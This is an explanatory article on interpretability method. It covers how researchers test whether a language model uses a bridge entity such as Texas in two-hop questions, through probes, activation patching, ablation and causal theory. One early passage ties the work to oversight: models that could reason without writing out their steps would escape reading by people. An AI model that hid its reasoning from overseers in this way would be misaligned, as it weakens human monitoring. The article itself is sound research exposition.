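# Necessity and sufficiency criteria for saying that a language model uses an intermediate representation

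## Two-hop questions, bridge entities and why a readable bridge may be unused

While a language model processes a question, it produces large arrays of numbers from which researchers can often recover facts that appear in neither the question nor the answer. A pattern of internal activity that stands for such a fact is an intermediate representation. The model may not rely on a representation that researchers find. Some tests check whether the model needs the representation to produce its answer (necessity), and others check whether changing the representation is enough to change the answer (sufficiency). Their results do not always agree.

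The usual test case is the two-hop question, which takes two lookups, the second about the result of the first. In "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", the first hop goes from Dallas to Texas and the second from Texas to Austin. Texas is the bridge entity. Neither the question nor the answer names it, but a person working the question out in the obvious way has to pass through it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, write the general case as (e₁, r₁, r₂) → e₃, a chain of the facts (e₁, r₁, e₂) and (e₂, r₂, e₃). In the example, e₁ is Dallas, r₁ is "state containing", e₂ is Texas, r₂ is "capital of" and e₃ is Austin.

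A model can answer "Austin" without using Texas as an intermediate step. Dallas and Austin may have appeared together often enough in its training text for it to learn a direct link between them. Such a link is called a shortcut because it bypasses the bridge entity. A network can also have redundancy, meaning that it has both routes, or holds the bridge in more than one place, and either route or copy can produce the answer without the other. Redundancy makes the tests hard to interpret, because if a researcher removes one route and the answer stays the same, the model may still have been using that route before it was removed.

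The distinction also matters for safety. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) argues that if models struggle with even two-hop inference when they cannot write out their steps, that is some evidence that the much longer reasoning needed to cause serious harm would also have to be written out, where people could read it. Shortcuts that pass for two-hop reasoning would make models look better at reasoning without writing out their steps than they are.

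### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the update to them, so each token position has a running total through the stack, called the residual stream. Gemma-3-4B-it, the small Google model that Zahedi, Zhu and Wu studied in *MicroLens* (2026), has 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. The vectors can be pictured as a grid with one column per token and one row per layer. A site is where a researcher intervenes in this grid, specified by a layer, a token position and sometimes only certain directions within the vector.

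The updates are written by multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which work within a single token position, and by attention, which moves information between positions. In attention, each position computes a query vector, compares it with key vectors from its own and earlier positions, and takes in information mainly from the best matches. Information therefore flows only forwards through the text. The cells above the last token can draw on the whole question, but those above "Dallas" cannot depend on any later word.

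At the top of the last column, the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This produces the logits, one score per token, which the softmax function converts into probabilities for the next token. If a model works through the Dallas question in two steps, this layout requires Texas to be represented in an early enough layer for a later one to look up its capital, and Austin to reach the last column by the final layer.

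### Reading a bridge out

Several kinds of readout can recover a bridge from a cell of the grid. A linear probe is a simple regression or classifier that researchers train on labelled activations, for instance to predict a city's state from the vector at the city's name. The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's final readout to an intermediate vector, as though the stack ended there, and ranks the resulting words. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens refine this by first mapping the vector towards the top of the stack. The tuned lens uses a learned map, and the Jacobian lens uses the average effect that small changes at that layer have on the final one. These lenses rank single tokens, so a bridge such as "black hole" may surface only as "black". Other decoders produce free text. Patchscopes and SelfIE, for example, insert an activation into a new prompt and have a language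 model describe it. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, warn that a plausible description may not reflect the activation, because familiar word associations can override what it carries. If a readout succeeds, information about the bridge is present at that site in a form the method can recover. Failure is only weak evidence that the information is absent, since another method may succeed on the same vectors. At the city token in Gemma, Zahedi and colleagues found the state among the Jacobian lens's top five words from about layer 7, but among the logit lens's top five only from layer 22. No readout can show whether later layers use the information, because reading an activation changes nothing in the network.

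### Dallas, Texas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

We have to intervene on a model to find out whether it uses the information. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model Anthropic released in October 2024. They first built a replacement model, in which the MLP neurons are replaced by 30 million "features", units that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then traced how the features drove one another on this prompt and grouped those with related meanings. In the resulting graph, the Dallas features drive Texas features, and the features for the word "capital" drive a group that promotes saying the name of a capital. The Texas group and the capital groups together promote "Austin".

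Lindsey and colleagues conclude that genuine two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning. The shortcut they had suggested as a possibility was a completion memorised from a similar sentence in the training data. So, by their account, the model has another way to reach the answer even in the standard example of a used bridge.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers checked it by intervening in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features stayed largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. For the decisive test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which California features were active. They then returned to the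 Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Some replacements with places that are not U.S. states worked only with a stronger intervention.

Swapping out a Texas representation that played no part in the computation would not have this effect, so the swap is good evidence that what the model does with the bridge can determine the answer. It is much weaker evidence about the shortcut, the direct link from Dallas to Austin. A strong injection of California can outweigh that link even if the link is not weak, and we can't tell from the result what Haiku would have answered if the Texas features had merely been absent. We can't tell from the suppression experiments either, because Lindsey and colleagues clamped features to a negative multiple of their normal value, which goes further than removing them. They also selected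 the cases they published, which they describe as successes and existence proofs, and report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Readable variables that do no work

The opposite outcome is easiest to see where the right algorithm is known in advance. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small two-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, on strings of correctly nested brackets. In the string ([{}]), the depth, or number of open brackets, runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and a model has to know its type to close it correctly. A model might well track depth too, but depth alone does not determine which closing bracket comes next. The basic models got 98% to 100% of long-distance closings right,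 where the closing bracket is at least ten positions from the opening one.

A linear probe could read depth from the residual stream of these networks, with a correlation of about 0.67 in a basic model. Sharma and colleagues then deleted the directions that the probe had found, replacing each vector h with h − Ph, where Ph is the part of h along those directions. They report that accuracy did not drop on four harder versions of the task, with more bracket types, deeper nesting or both, although the probe accounted for 71% to 89% of the variance in depth there. Next they cut a single attention link in the second layer, from the closing bracket to the top of the stack, and long-distance accuracy fell by 97 percentage points. Cutting a randomly chosen link lowered it by 1.4 points.

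They ran the same deletion on a second readable variable, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the two directions most closely aligned with it did not lower a basic model's performance, while removing two random directions lowered it by about 20 points on average. The contrast weakens as more directions are removed. Removing 16 of the 64 dimensions lowered performance by 32 points on average when they were the probe's directions, and by twice that when they were random.

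Calling depth and distance unused would still go too far. In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues deleted the probe-aligned components from the queries and keys, the vectors that decide where attention goes. The share of attention landing on the top of the stack, normally close to 1, then fell by between 0.78 and 0.89. The decodable directions therefore appear to help direct the attention on which the answer depends. The first deletion may have done no harm partly because its directions came from probes that read the output of the final block. Attention has already retrieved the bracket by then, so a deletion at that point comes too late to affect the retrieval. The zero effect was measured at that one site and does not support a claim about the whole network.

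The same study includes a case of redundancy. Sharma and colleagues trained the architecture four times on simple English sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. In three of the four networks, cutting the second layer's link from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. The fourth also carried the subject's number through the first layer, so accuracy collapsed only when they cut the link in both layers. Testing that network with the single cut would have underestimated how much it depends on attention to the subject.

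A readable bridge entity can go unused, much as in the cases of brackets and verb agreement. Zhang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. The training data included every individual fact, but only some of the two-hop questions that can be built from them. By layer 5, the logit lens showed the bridge clearly at the position of the first relation. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions when the second fact had also served as a second hop in training. When the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

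Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to the upper layers never having learned to look up a fact from a bridge. For single facts, the lower layers already produce the answer, and the upper layers need only pass it to the output. Consistent with this, the step from layer 5 to the output was almost perfectly linear for single facts and much less so for two-hop questions. The failure also went away when the lower and upper four layers shared one set of weights, which let the upper layers perform the lookups the lower layers had learned. The original network therefore computed the bridge, but its upper layers could not use it. In a pretrained model, an unused copy of the bridge can be harder to notice because the model still answers correctly. Zahedi and colleagues could read Texas at two tokens of the Dallas question, but swapping in another state reliably changed the answer to that state's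 capital at only one of them.

### How well models answer without writing out their steps

A model's accuracy on two-hop questions, when it must answer at once, limits how much there is to explain. The 2024 study found that models often failed such questions even when they could answer both single-hop questions, with some signs of improvement at larger scale. *ImplicitHop* (2026) still found a gap when it tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning switched off. The models knew every fact involved, but their accuracy from memory was between 37% and 64% on two-hop questions and 12% or less on four-hop questions.

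The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. They answered at least 94% of questions correctly for up to three hops, even with 16 decoy chains mixed in and invented names that prevented them from relying on memory. Their difficulty is therefore more with chaining facts they have to recall than with chaining itself. Small models that have only been pretrained are unreliable even when the prompt contains the facts. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and gave them three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question. Guessing scores 33.3%, and no model beat it reliably. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts.

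Small open models, the easiest for researchers to analyze internally, answer about half of two-hop questions correctly from memory. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that three models of between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters each answered 11 or 12 of 20 questions correctly on a first phrasing, although they answered nearly every single-hop question correctly. In another study, Gemma-3-4B-it answered 25 of 46 questions about U.S. states and 30 of 51 about countries. The typical error in both studies was to give the bridge entity instead of the final answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country or "Florida" for the capital of the state containing Tampa. In those cases the model plainly completed only the first hop. Both studies ran their causal experiments only on questions the model had answered correctly, so their findings about bridge use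 cover roughly half of the questions posed.

In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested closed models on harder questions, each with four hops, four answer options and a step of arithmetic or counting. GPT-5.4 scored 49% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 55% when answering directly, compared with 71% and 73% with written reasoning. Across the models tested, direct answers were right only about 60% of the time even when the model could answer every hop separately. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have since had successors, and four-hop scores cannot be converted into two-hop scores, but the results are consistent with those for open models.

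None of these scores shows whether an answer came through the bridge or by a shortcut. Researchers use four criteria to distinguish the two. Ablation effect size is how much worse the answer gets when a researcher replaces the bridge's representation with a value meant to carry no information about the bridge. For interchange-intervention accuracy, the researcher instead replaces the representation with the one from the same site in a run on another question, and measures the share of cases in which the model gives the answer that a hypothesised two-hop computation predicts. Alignment with a causal model requires a stated mapping between the variables of that hypothesised computation and parts of the network's activity, such that intervening on a variable and intervening on the corresponding part have matching effects. Counterfactual consistency is the agreement between the model's answer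 and the answer its own second-hop knowledge implies, measured both when the bridge changes and when it stays the same.

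## What necessity and sufficiency mean for a hidden state

All four criteria rest on claims about what a model would have answered if its internal state had been different. Philosophers, lawyers and statisticians developed most of the vocabulary for such claims before language models existed. They also found that this vocabulary causes problems when an effect has more than one possible cause, as it does in a model with a shortcut.

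### But-for dependence and Pearl's probabilities

In the but-for test, the simplest test of necessity, a supposed cause is necessary if the outcome would not have occurred without it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) states the test for a system of equations. A variable passes if the outcome occurs, but changing the variable to at least one other value and letting the rest of the system respond would prevent it. For the Dallas question, the variable is the vector at a site where Texas is readable, and the outcome is the answer "Austin".

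Taken literally, this criterion is too easy to satisfy in a neural network. "Some other value" could be any list of numbers of the right length, and a large random vector will ruin the answer at many sites that have nothing to do with Texas. A useful claim of necessity must therefore specify the replacement value.

Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, turned the but-for test into a probability and gave it a counterpart for sufficiency. The definitions need four events:

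- x: the site holds its Texas state.
- x′: the site holds the stated replacement, for instance the California state from the same question about Oakland.
- y: the model answers "Austin".
- y′: the model gives any other answer.

A subscript marks a hypothetical. The term y_x means that the model would answer "Austin" if the site held Texas, and y′_{x′} means that it would answer something else if the site held California. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, evaluate such a term by deleting the equation that normally determines the variable, setting the variable to a constant and solving the remaining equations. Overwriting a vector and letting the later layers run does the same thing in a network. The two probabilities are:

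Probability of necessity: PN = P(y′_{x′} | x, y)

Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(y_x | x′, y′)

The bar means "given that", so the two probabilities concern different runs. Among the runs in which the site held Texas and the model answered "Austin", PN is the share in which the model would have answered differently had the site held California. Among the runs in which the site held California and the model did not answer "Austin", PS is the share in which the model would have answered "Austin" had the site held Texas. In medicine, PS is the chance that a healthy person who was never exposed to a hazard would have fallen ill if exposed.

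PN and PS can differ widely, as an invented example shows. A researcher has 100 questions about Texan cities, 80 of which the model answers with "Austin", and 100 about Californian cities, none of which it answers with "Austin". Writing the California state into the 80 successful runs changes only 20 answers, because a shortcut preserves the other 60, so PN is 0.25. Writing the Texas state into the 100 Californian runs produces "Austin" in 70 of them, so PS is 0.7. Tian and Pearl also define the probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, which here is the share of all runs that would produce "Austin" with the Texas state and a different answer with the California state. That is 90 out of 200, or 0.45, which matches their identity PNS = P(x, y)·PN + P(x′, y′)·PS = 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7. The identity relates the three quantities, but neither PN nor PS determines the other. Pearl concludes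 that necessity and sufficiency are separate aspects of causation and that an explanation of a particular event should use both.

An epidemiologist can't observe the same patient both with and without the exposure, so most of Tian and Pearl's work goes into bounding these probabilities from group statistics. Researchers who study a network can run the same question with and without an ablation and count the answers that change, but averages alone don't show how many changed in each direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a necessity score as 1 minus the ratio of performance after ablation to performance before it. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right before the ablation and 45 after, the score is 0.25. But if the ablation spoiled 20 right answers and corrected 5 wrong ones, PN is 20 out of 60, or 0.33.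 When performance means accuracy, the score equals PN only if the ablation never turns a wrong answer into a right one, and otherwise it understates PN.

A bridge can also take more than two values. Tian and Pearl call the extension to many values straightforward, and *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022) derives bounds for that case. For two-hop questions, the two-valued version treats every changed answer alike. The event y′ covers "Sacramento", "Dallas" and gibberish, so a patch that breaks the model raises PN as much as one that makes it answer for California.

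Also, if B depends on A and C depends on B, C may not depend on A. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) gives a standard example from philosophy, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. In a network, changing the city may change the vector at a site, and overwriting that vector may change the answer, even though the answer does not depend on the city through that site. This can happen when the city affects one part of the vector and the answer depends on another.

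### Noising and denoising

Researchers usually test these claims by activation patching, copying an activation from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Both require a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Here the Dallas question can be the clean prompt and the Oakland question the corrupted one.

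- In noising, the clean run is the base and the corrupted run is the source. The researcher writes the Oakland activation into the Dallas run and checks whether "Austin" disappears. If it does, Heimersheim and Nanda call the original activation necessary to maintain the behaviour.
- In denoising, the corrupted run is the base and the clean run is the source. The researcher writes the Dallas activation into the Oakland run and checks whether "Austin" appears. If it does, they call the activation sufficient to restore the behaviour.

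They stress that neither result implies the other. One patched run can still provide evidence about both kinds of claim, because the Oakland question has its own answer. When the California representation is patched into the Dallas run, losing "Austin" is a noising result for the Dallas answer, and getting "Sacramento" is a denoising result for the Oakland answer. A patch that only damages the computation would remove "Austin" without producing "Sacramento".

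Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up circuit to show why noising and denoising give different results. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". When the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising the input vector of either word, the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising just one of these restores the completion only if it is the neuron. Restoring "Nobel" alone, or the head alone, leaves "Peace" corrupted. Restoring the neuron works because its activation comes from a clean run and already reflects both words and the head's output.

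This limits what denoising can show about a bridge. An activation taken from late in the Dallas run may already contain Austin. If so, copying it into the Oakland run would produce "Austin" without showing that the model had looked up the capital of Texas.

### Three claims that share the word "sufficient"

*Sufficiency to redirect* means that changing the representation alone is enough to change the answer to the one the new content implies. The swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku met this standard, even though the California representation also had to outweigh any shortcut from Dallas to the original answer.

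*Sufficiency to restore* means that returning the original representation to a corrupted run brings back the original answer. How hard this is depends on the corruption. A prompt of random words may produce no strong rival answer, but it also lacks the request for a capital, so restoring the representation of Texas will fail even in a model that relies on it. If the corrupted prompt is the Oakland question, restoring "Austin" is the same operation as redirecting the Oakland run.

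A set of components is *sufficient in isolation* if it still produces the answer after a researcher replaces everything else. Barez and colleagues compute a sufficiency score by setting all components outside the set to reference values and dividing the remaining performance by the original performance. A whole circuit, meaning all the components that carry out a task, could pass this test, but a bridge representation alone could hardly do so, because the later components that turn Texas into Austin would be fixed at reference values.

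A denoising patch is a much weaker test than isolation because the later layers can still respond. The survey's appendix conflates the two. It defines sufficiency as the behaviour occurring when only the chosen components are active, but tests it by patching those components into a corrupted run. A bridge could pass that test without meeting the definition. Pearl's PS matches redirection or restoration, depending on what x′ stands for, and has no direct counterpart to isolation.

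### AND, OR and additive gates

Whether a patch can detect a component depends on how that component combines with others. Heimersheim and Nanda consider a component C with two inputs, A and B, joined by an AND gate (C needs both) or an OR gate (either is enough). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third type, the ADDER gate, in which the inputs' contributions sum.

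All three gates can occur in a two-hop question. The model needs both Texas and the request for a capital to look up Austin, so these inputs form an AND gate. A bridge route and a shortcut form an OR gate if either alone can produce "Austin", and so do two copies of the bridge. If each route adds to the score of "Austin", they form an additive gate. The table shows the effect of patching A alone and of patching both inputs. Patching B alone has the same effect as patching A alone.

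| Gate | Noising A | Noising A and B | Denoising A | Denoising A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | answer lost | answer lost | no change | answer restored |
| OR | no change | answer lost | answer restored | answer restored |
| Additive | score falls | score falls further | score partly recovers | score recovers |

When we patch one input at a time, noising detects both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate. Denoising does the reverse, and both methods detect additive inputs. If a model has a working bridge route and an equally good shortcut, noising the bridge will show no effect, much as a single cut did not make the verb-agreement network with two routes fail.

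Many automated searches test components one at a time and permanently remove any that seem to make no difference. Chen and colleagues show that such a search, when it uses noising, keeps only one input of an OR gate, and which one it keeps depends on the order of removal. If the search tests the shortcut first, it removes the shortcut and must then keep the bridge, because removing both would change the output; the reverse order leaves the shortcut instead.

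To remedy this, they search in both directions and classify a connection as AND if only noising detects it, as OR if only denoising does, and as additive if both do. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They cut one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, one cut had about as much effect as two. For OR gates, one cut had little effect, and for additive gates, two cuts had much more effect than one. The single-cut result for OR gates follows almost entirely from how they classified the connections, so the comparison with two cuts is more informative. The classification also depends on the two searches keeping a similar number of connections. If one search keeps many more, the method will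 label some additive connections as AND or OR.

An additive circuit can also look like an AND or an OR gate if the researcher records only the model's top answer. Suppose the bridge route adds 3 to the score of "Austin", the shortcut adds 2, and deleting a route removes only its contribution. Whether each route seems necessary then depends on the score of the best rival answer.

- With the rival at 4, losing either route loses the answer, as in an AND gate.
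- With the rival at 1, either route is enough, as in an OR gate.
- With the rival at 2.5, the bridge is both necessary and sufficient, and the shortcut is neither.

The two routes work the same way in all three cases. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure the difference between the scores of the right and wrong answers, which would reflect both contributions every time.

### Overdetermination and preemption

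Philosophers have long called the OR-gate case overdetermination, where several causes are each enough for an effect. In the usual example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. The bottle would still have shattered if either one of them hadn't thrown, so by the but-for test neither throw broke it, which can't be right. The equivalent in a two-hop question is a model in which the bridge and the shortcut both support "Austin" at once, each strongly enough to produce that answer alone.

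In preemption, one cause produces the effect and prevents a second from doing so. Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, so only her throw caused the break, but Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it. Similarly, a model might find Austin through Texas and use a memorised link only if that lookup failed. Ablating the Texas representation would then leave the answer unchanged, as in the overdetermined model, even though the memorised link contributed nothing in the ordinary run.

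Mueller argues from such cases that interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes. Researchers typically intervene on one component at a time and discard those whose effect falls below a threshold. If some kinds of information are more likely than others to have several copies, the results will underrepresent those kinds. Intervening on combinations of components would help, but there are too many. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. As a more practical approach, Mueller suggests pairing removal with injection, and counting a component as a cause if removing it weakens the behaviour or if activating it where it was inactive produces the behaviour.

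It is less certain how often this happens in real models. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, they usually add up, so each contributes a measurable part of it. The OR connections that Chen and colleagues report in GPT-2 small come closer to a demonstration. Cutting one connection into a component leaves its other input unchanged, so no backup has to switch on.

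Preemption has better support. Researchers have found that when they ablate the head that normally does a job, backup heads take over. Mueller says that ablation would find the normal head and miss the backup, but this does not follow from the bottle example, where removing Suzy's throw changes nothing. The claim still holds in practice because backups compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect, leaving about 30% visible.

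### Two repairs and the experiments they call for

One repair is to require less than but-for necessity. In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie described a cause as a necessary part of a set of conditions that is enough for the effect, even if other sets would also have been enough. Legal theory has a similar rule, the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a sufficient set. Suzy's throw passes this test when both rocks hit together, because her throw, the bottle's position and the fragility of glass are enough to shatter the bottle, and that set is no longer enough if her throw is removed.

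To apply this to a network, a researcher can noise the shortcut and leave the bridge route clean. If the model still answers "Austin", the clean components form a sufficient set. If noising the bridge as well makes "Austin" disappear, the bridge was a necessary element of that set. The experiment can mislead when noising the shortcut activates a bridge route that had been idle, so it is worth checking that the components that read the bridge were as active in the ordinary run as after the shortcut was noised.

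The other repair comes from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, who look for dependence under a contingency, a stated setting of other variables. In Halpern's latest version, which Dyrkolbotn sets out, a set of variables is a cause if it meets three conditions:

1. The outcome actually occurred.
2. Changing the set would have prevented the outcome, if we hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
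3. No smaller set would do.

This gives the right answer for preemption. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. In a network, the researcher records the backup's activation in the ordinary run, holds the backup at that value, and then replaces the bridge. If the model no longer answers "Austin", the bridge was producing that answer. The researcher must not hold fixed the components through which the bridge acts, since that would hide its effect.

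Under simultaneous overdetermination, Halpern's version counts the two throws together as the cause and each throw as only part of it. The matching experiment replaces the bridge and the shortcut separately and then together. If only the joint replacement removes the answer, both belong to the cause. The joint result alone would be very weak evidence for this, because a model that relied entirely on the shortcut would also lose its answer when both were replaced. Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions also allowed some contingencies that did not occur, such as Billy not throwing. They therefore count each throw as a cause by itself and lead to the same pair of runs as the NESS test.

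### Replacement values, background and prompts

Under both repairs, the verdict depends on how the researcher sets up the test. Dyrkolbotn shows this with a poisoning example. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, Julie gives him a full one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given nothing, Jane does not count as a cause under either the NESS test or Halpern's version. If Julie's only alternative was to give half a lethal dose, Jane counts as a cause under both, even though the actual events are the same. Dyrkolbotn finds this dependence on Julie's options unreasonable and would count both women as contributors unless independent evidence showed that one of them had been preempted.

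Ablation has the same problem when the model holds two copies of a bridge, one strong enough to support the answer alone and the other half as strong. If the researcher sets the strong copy to zero, the answer disappears even with the weak copy in place, so the weak copy does not count as a cause. If the researcher instead replaces the strong copy with an average that preserves half its signal, the answer disappears only when the weak copy is also ablated, so both copies count as causes.

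Other replacement values also have problems. An average can be a combination of activations that no input produces. For example, if two neurons' activations always lie on a circle, their average is at the centre. Random noise has to be strong enough, and Heimersheim and Nanda report that a model could recover the right answer when the noise was slightly weaker than in the original experiments. Using an activation from another question tests only what differs between the two questions. Replacing Dallas with Houston changes the city but not the state, so it can't test the bridge. Replacing Dallas with Oakland changes both, but if the site also carries the city, the model might get "Sacramento" directly from Oakland through a memorised link.

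The measured effect of a patch depends on which other components can respond to it. In an ordinary patch, every later component responds to the change, including any that amplify or cancel it. Path patching lets the change reach only one chosen component. A patch can therefore have a large effect along one path and almost none overall, so anyone who claims that the bridge "has an effect" should specify which kind they mean.

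A result may not hold for prompts other than those used to produce it. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model name a country. They may look like duplicates on a narrow set of questions, but a wider set would show that they differ. Shortcuts probably vary across prompts too, since a model will have seen Dallas and Austin together far more often than Austin and a small Texan town. If PN were 0.1 for large cities and 0.9 for small towns, a test set with the same number of correct answers from each group would give a PN of 0.5, which is far from the value for either group.

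## Ablation: does the answer suffer when the bridge is removed?

The first of the four criteria, ablation effect size, measures how much worse the answer gets without the bridge. The result depends on how the researcher scores the answer and what replaces the bridge, so two careful experiments on the same site can lead to different conclusions about whether the bridge matters.

### Three ways to score the loss

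Researchers commonly use three scores:

- Drop in accuracy: the share of questions answered correctly before the ablation, minus the share answered correctly after it.
- Drop in probability: P_clean(Austin) − P_ablated(Austin), averaged over questions.
- Drop in logit difference: the gap between the logits of "Austin" and a stated wrong answer, such as "Sacramento", before the ablation, minus the same gap after it.

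Logit difference can give a different result from accuracy and probability because softmax is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Suppose "Austin" and "Sacramento" are the only serious candidates. If an ablation cuts the logit difference from 8 to 4, the probability of "Austin" falls from 0.9997 to 0.98 and the answer stays the same. If it cuts the difference from 1 to −1, which is half as large a loss, the probability falls from 0.73 to 0.27 and the answer changes. When a model is very confident, an ablation can halve the logit difference and barely change accuracy or probability.

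The logit difference also misses some changes, because it compares only two answers. If the ablated model answers "Houston", the gap between "Austin" and "Sacramento" may be unchanged. The probability of "Austin" would fall in that case, but it also falls when the model merely shifts some probability to a word such as "called". In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked models to judge statements true or false, and scored them on raw logits because probabilities would have made the effect depend on the rest of the vocabulary. It is safest to report all three scores, along with the answers the ablated model gives.

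### What goes in the bridge's place

| Replacement | What the site holds afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | A vector of zeros | Often far from anything the network normally produces |
| Mean | The average activation over many questions | Keeps whatever the questions share, and may match no real input |
| Resampled | The activation from another question | Brings in that question's content, and varies from draw to draw |
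| Noised | The activation the model computes after random noise is added to the subject's input vector | Loses everything that depends on the subject |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage on average, found by a search | May supply a good default answer |

The choice can matter even where no later component is able to respond. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Removing part of the vector usually shortens it, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains gets larger. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the resulting change in the right answer's logit:

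Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

Here DE is the direct effect, the amount the ablated component itself adds to that logit, and ΔDE is the change in DE. Suppose the logit is 15, the component contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the component lowers the logit by 0.51, but the rescaling raises it by 0.30, so the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The ratio S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of those tokens with resampled values, 99% with means and 100% with zeros. For another head in that layer, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right answer, even though the head had supported it. Resampling disturbs the scale less, but its results vary widely with the replacement prompt, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The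 Hydra Effect*, averaged each ablation over 15 prompts.

Ahmad and colleagues place all of these replacement values on one scale. They take two prompts that differ only in the fact at issue and record the activation of a single direction on each, a(x) and a(x′). They then use the midpoint of the two activations, m, and their difference, Δ = a(x′) − a(x), to define the "dose" that any replacement value v delivers.

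λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose λ of +1 leaves the activation as it was, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the other prompt's value. Suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2 on the true statement, which goes well past the value for "false", and λ = +2 on the false statement, which strengthens the original signal. Zero ablation removes the information in neither case. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on individual pairs, especially those with a small contrast.

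Researchers must also decide how much of the vector to replace. Ahmad and colleagues change one direction at a time. In each of their four models, swapping one or two directions to the other prompt's values removed 53% to 57% of the model's total margin between true and false, leaving nearly half in place. Replacing the whole vector removes every copy of the bridge at that site, whatever its direction, but it also removes the city, the request for a capital, and anything else the site holds.

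### Two studies of multi-hop questions

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ablated whole activations in two open models, GPT-J-6B and Llama3-8B. They used MQuAKE, a set of questions about real facts with up to four hops, and kept only those where the model answered both the full question and each of its hops correctly. That left 408 questions for GPT-J and 1,214 for Llama.

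They first tested whether the first bridge was readable in an earlier layer than the final answer, as it should be if a model works through the hops in order. On Llama's two-hop questions, the bridge first appeared at the subject around layer 5 on average, and the answer at the last token around layer 10. On four-hop questions the average order reversed, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the first bridge at 5.6. Among questions where both were readable, the answer appeared in an earlier layer than the first bridge in 37% of two-hop, 46% of three-hop and 70% of four-hop questions. In GPT-J, however, the four-hop answer still appeared after the first bridge on average (layer 9.5 against 5.4).

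To see which activations mattered, Liu and colleagues ran each question twice, once as normal and once with random noise added to the subject's input vector. They then copied one activation, at token position i and layer l, from the noised run into the normal one. Their intervention effect is the drop in the probability of the correct answer o:

IE(i, l) = P_clean[o] − P_patch^(i,l)[o]

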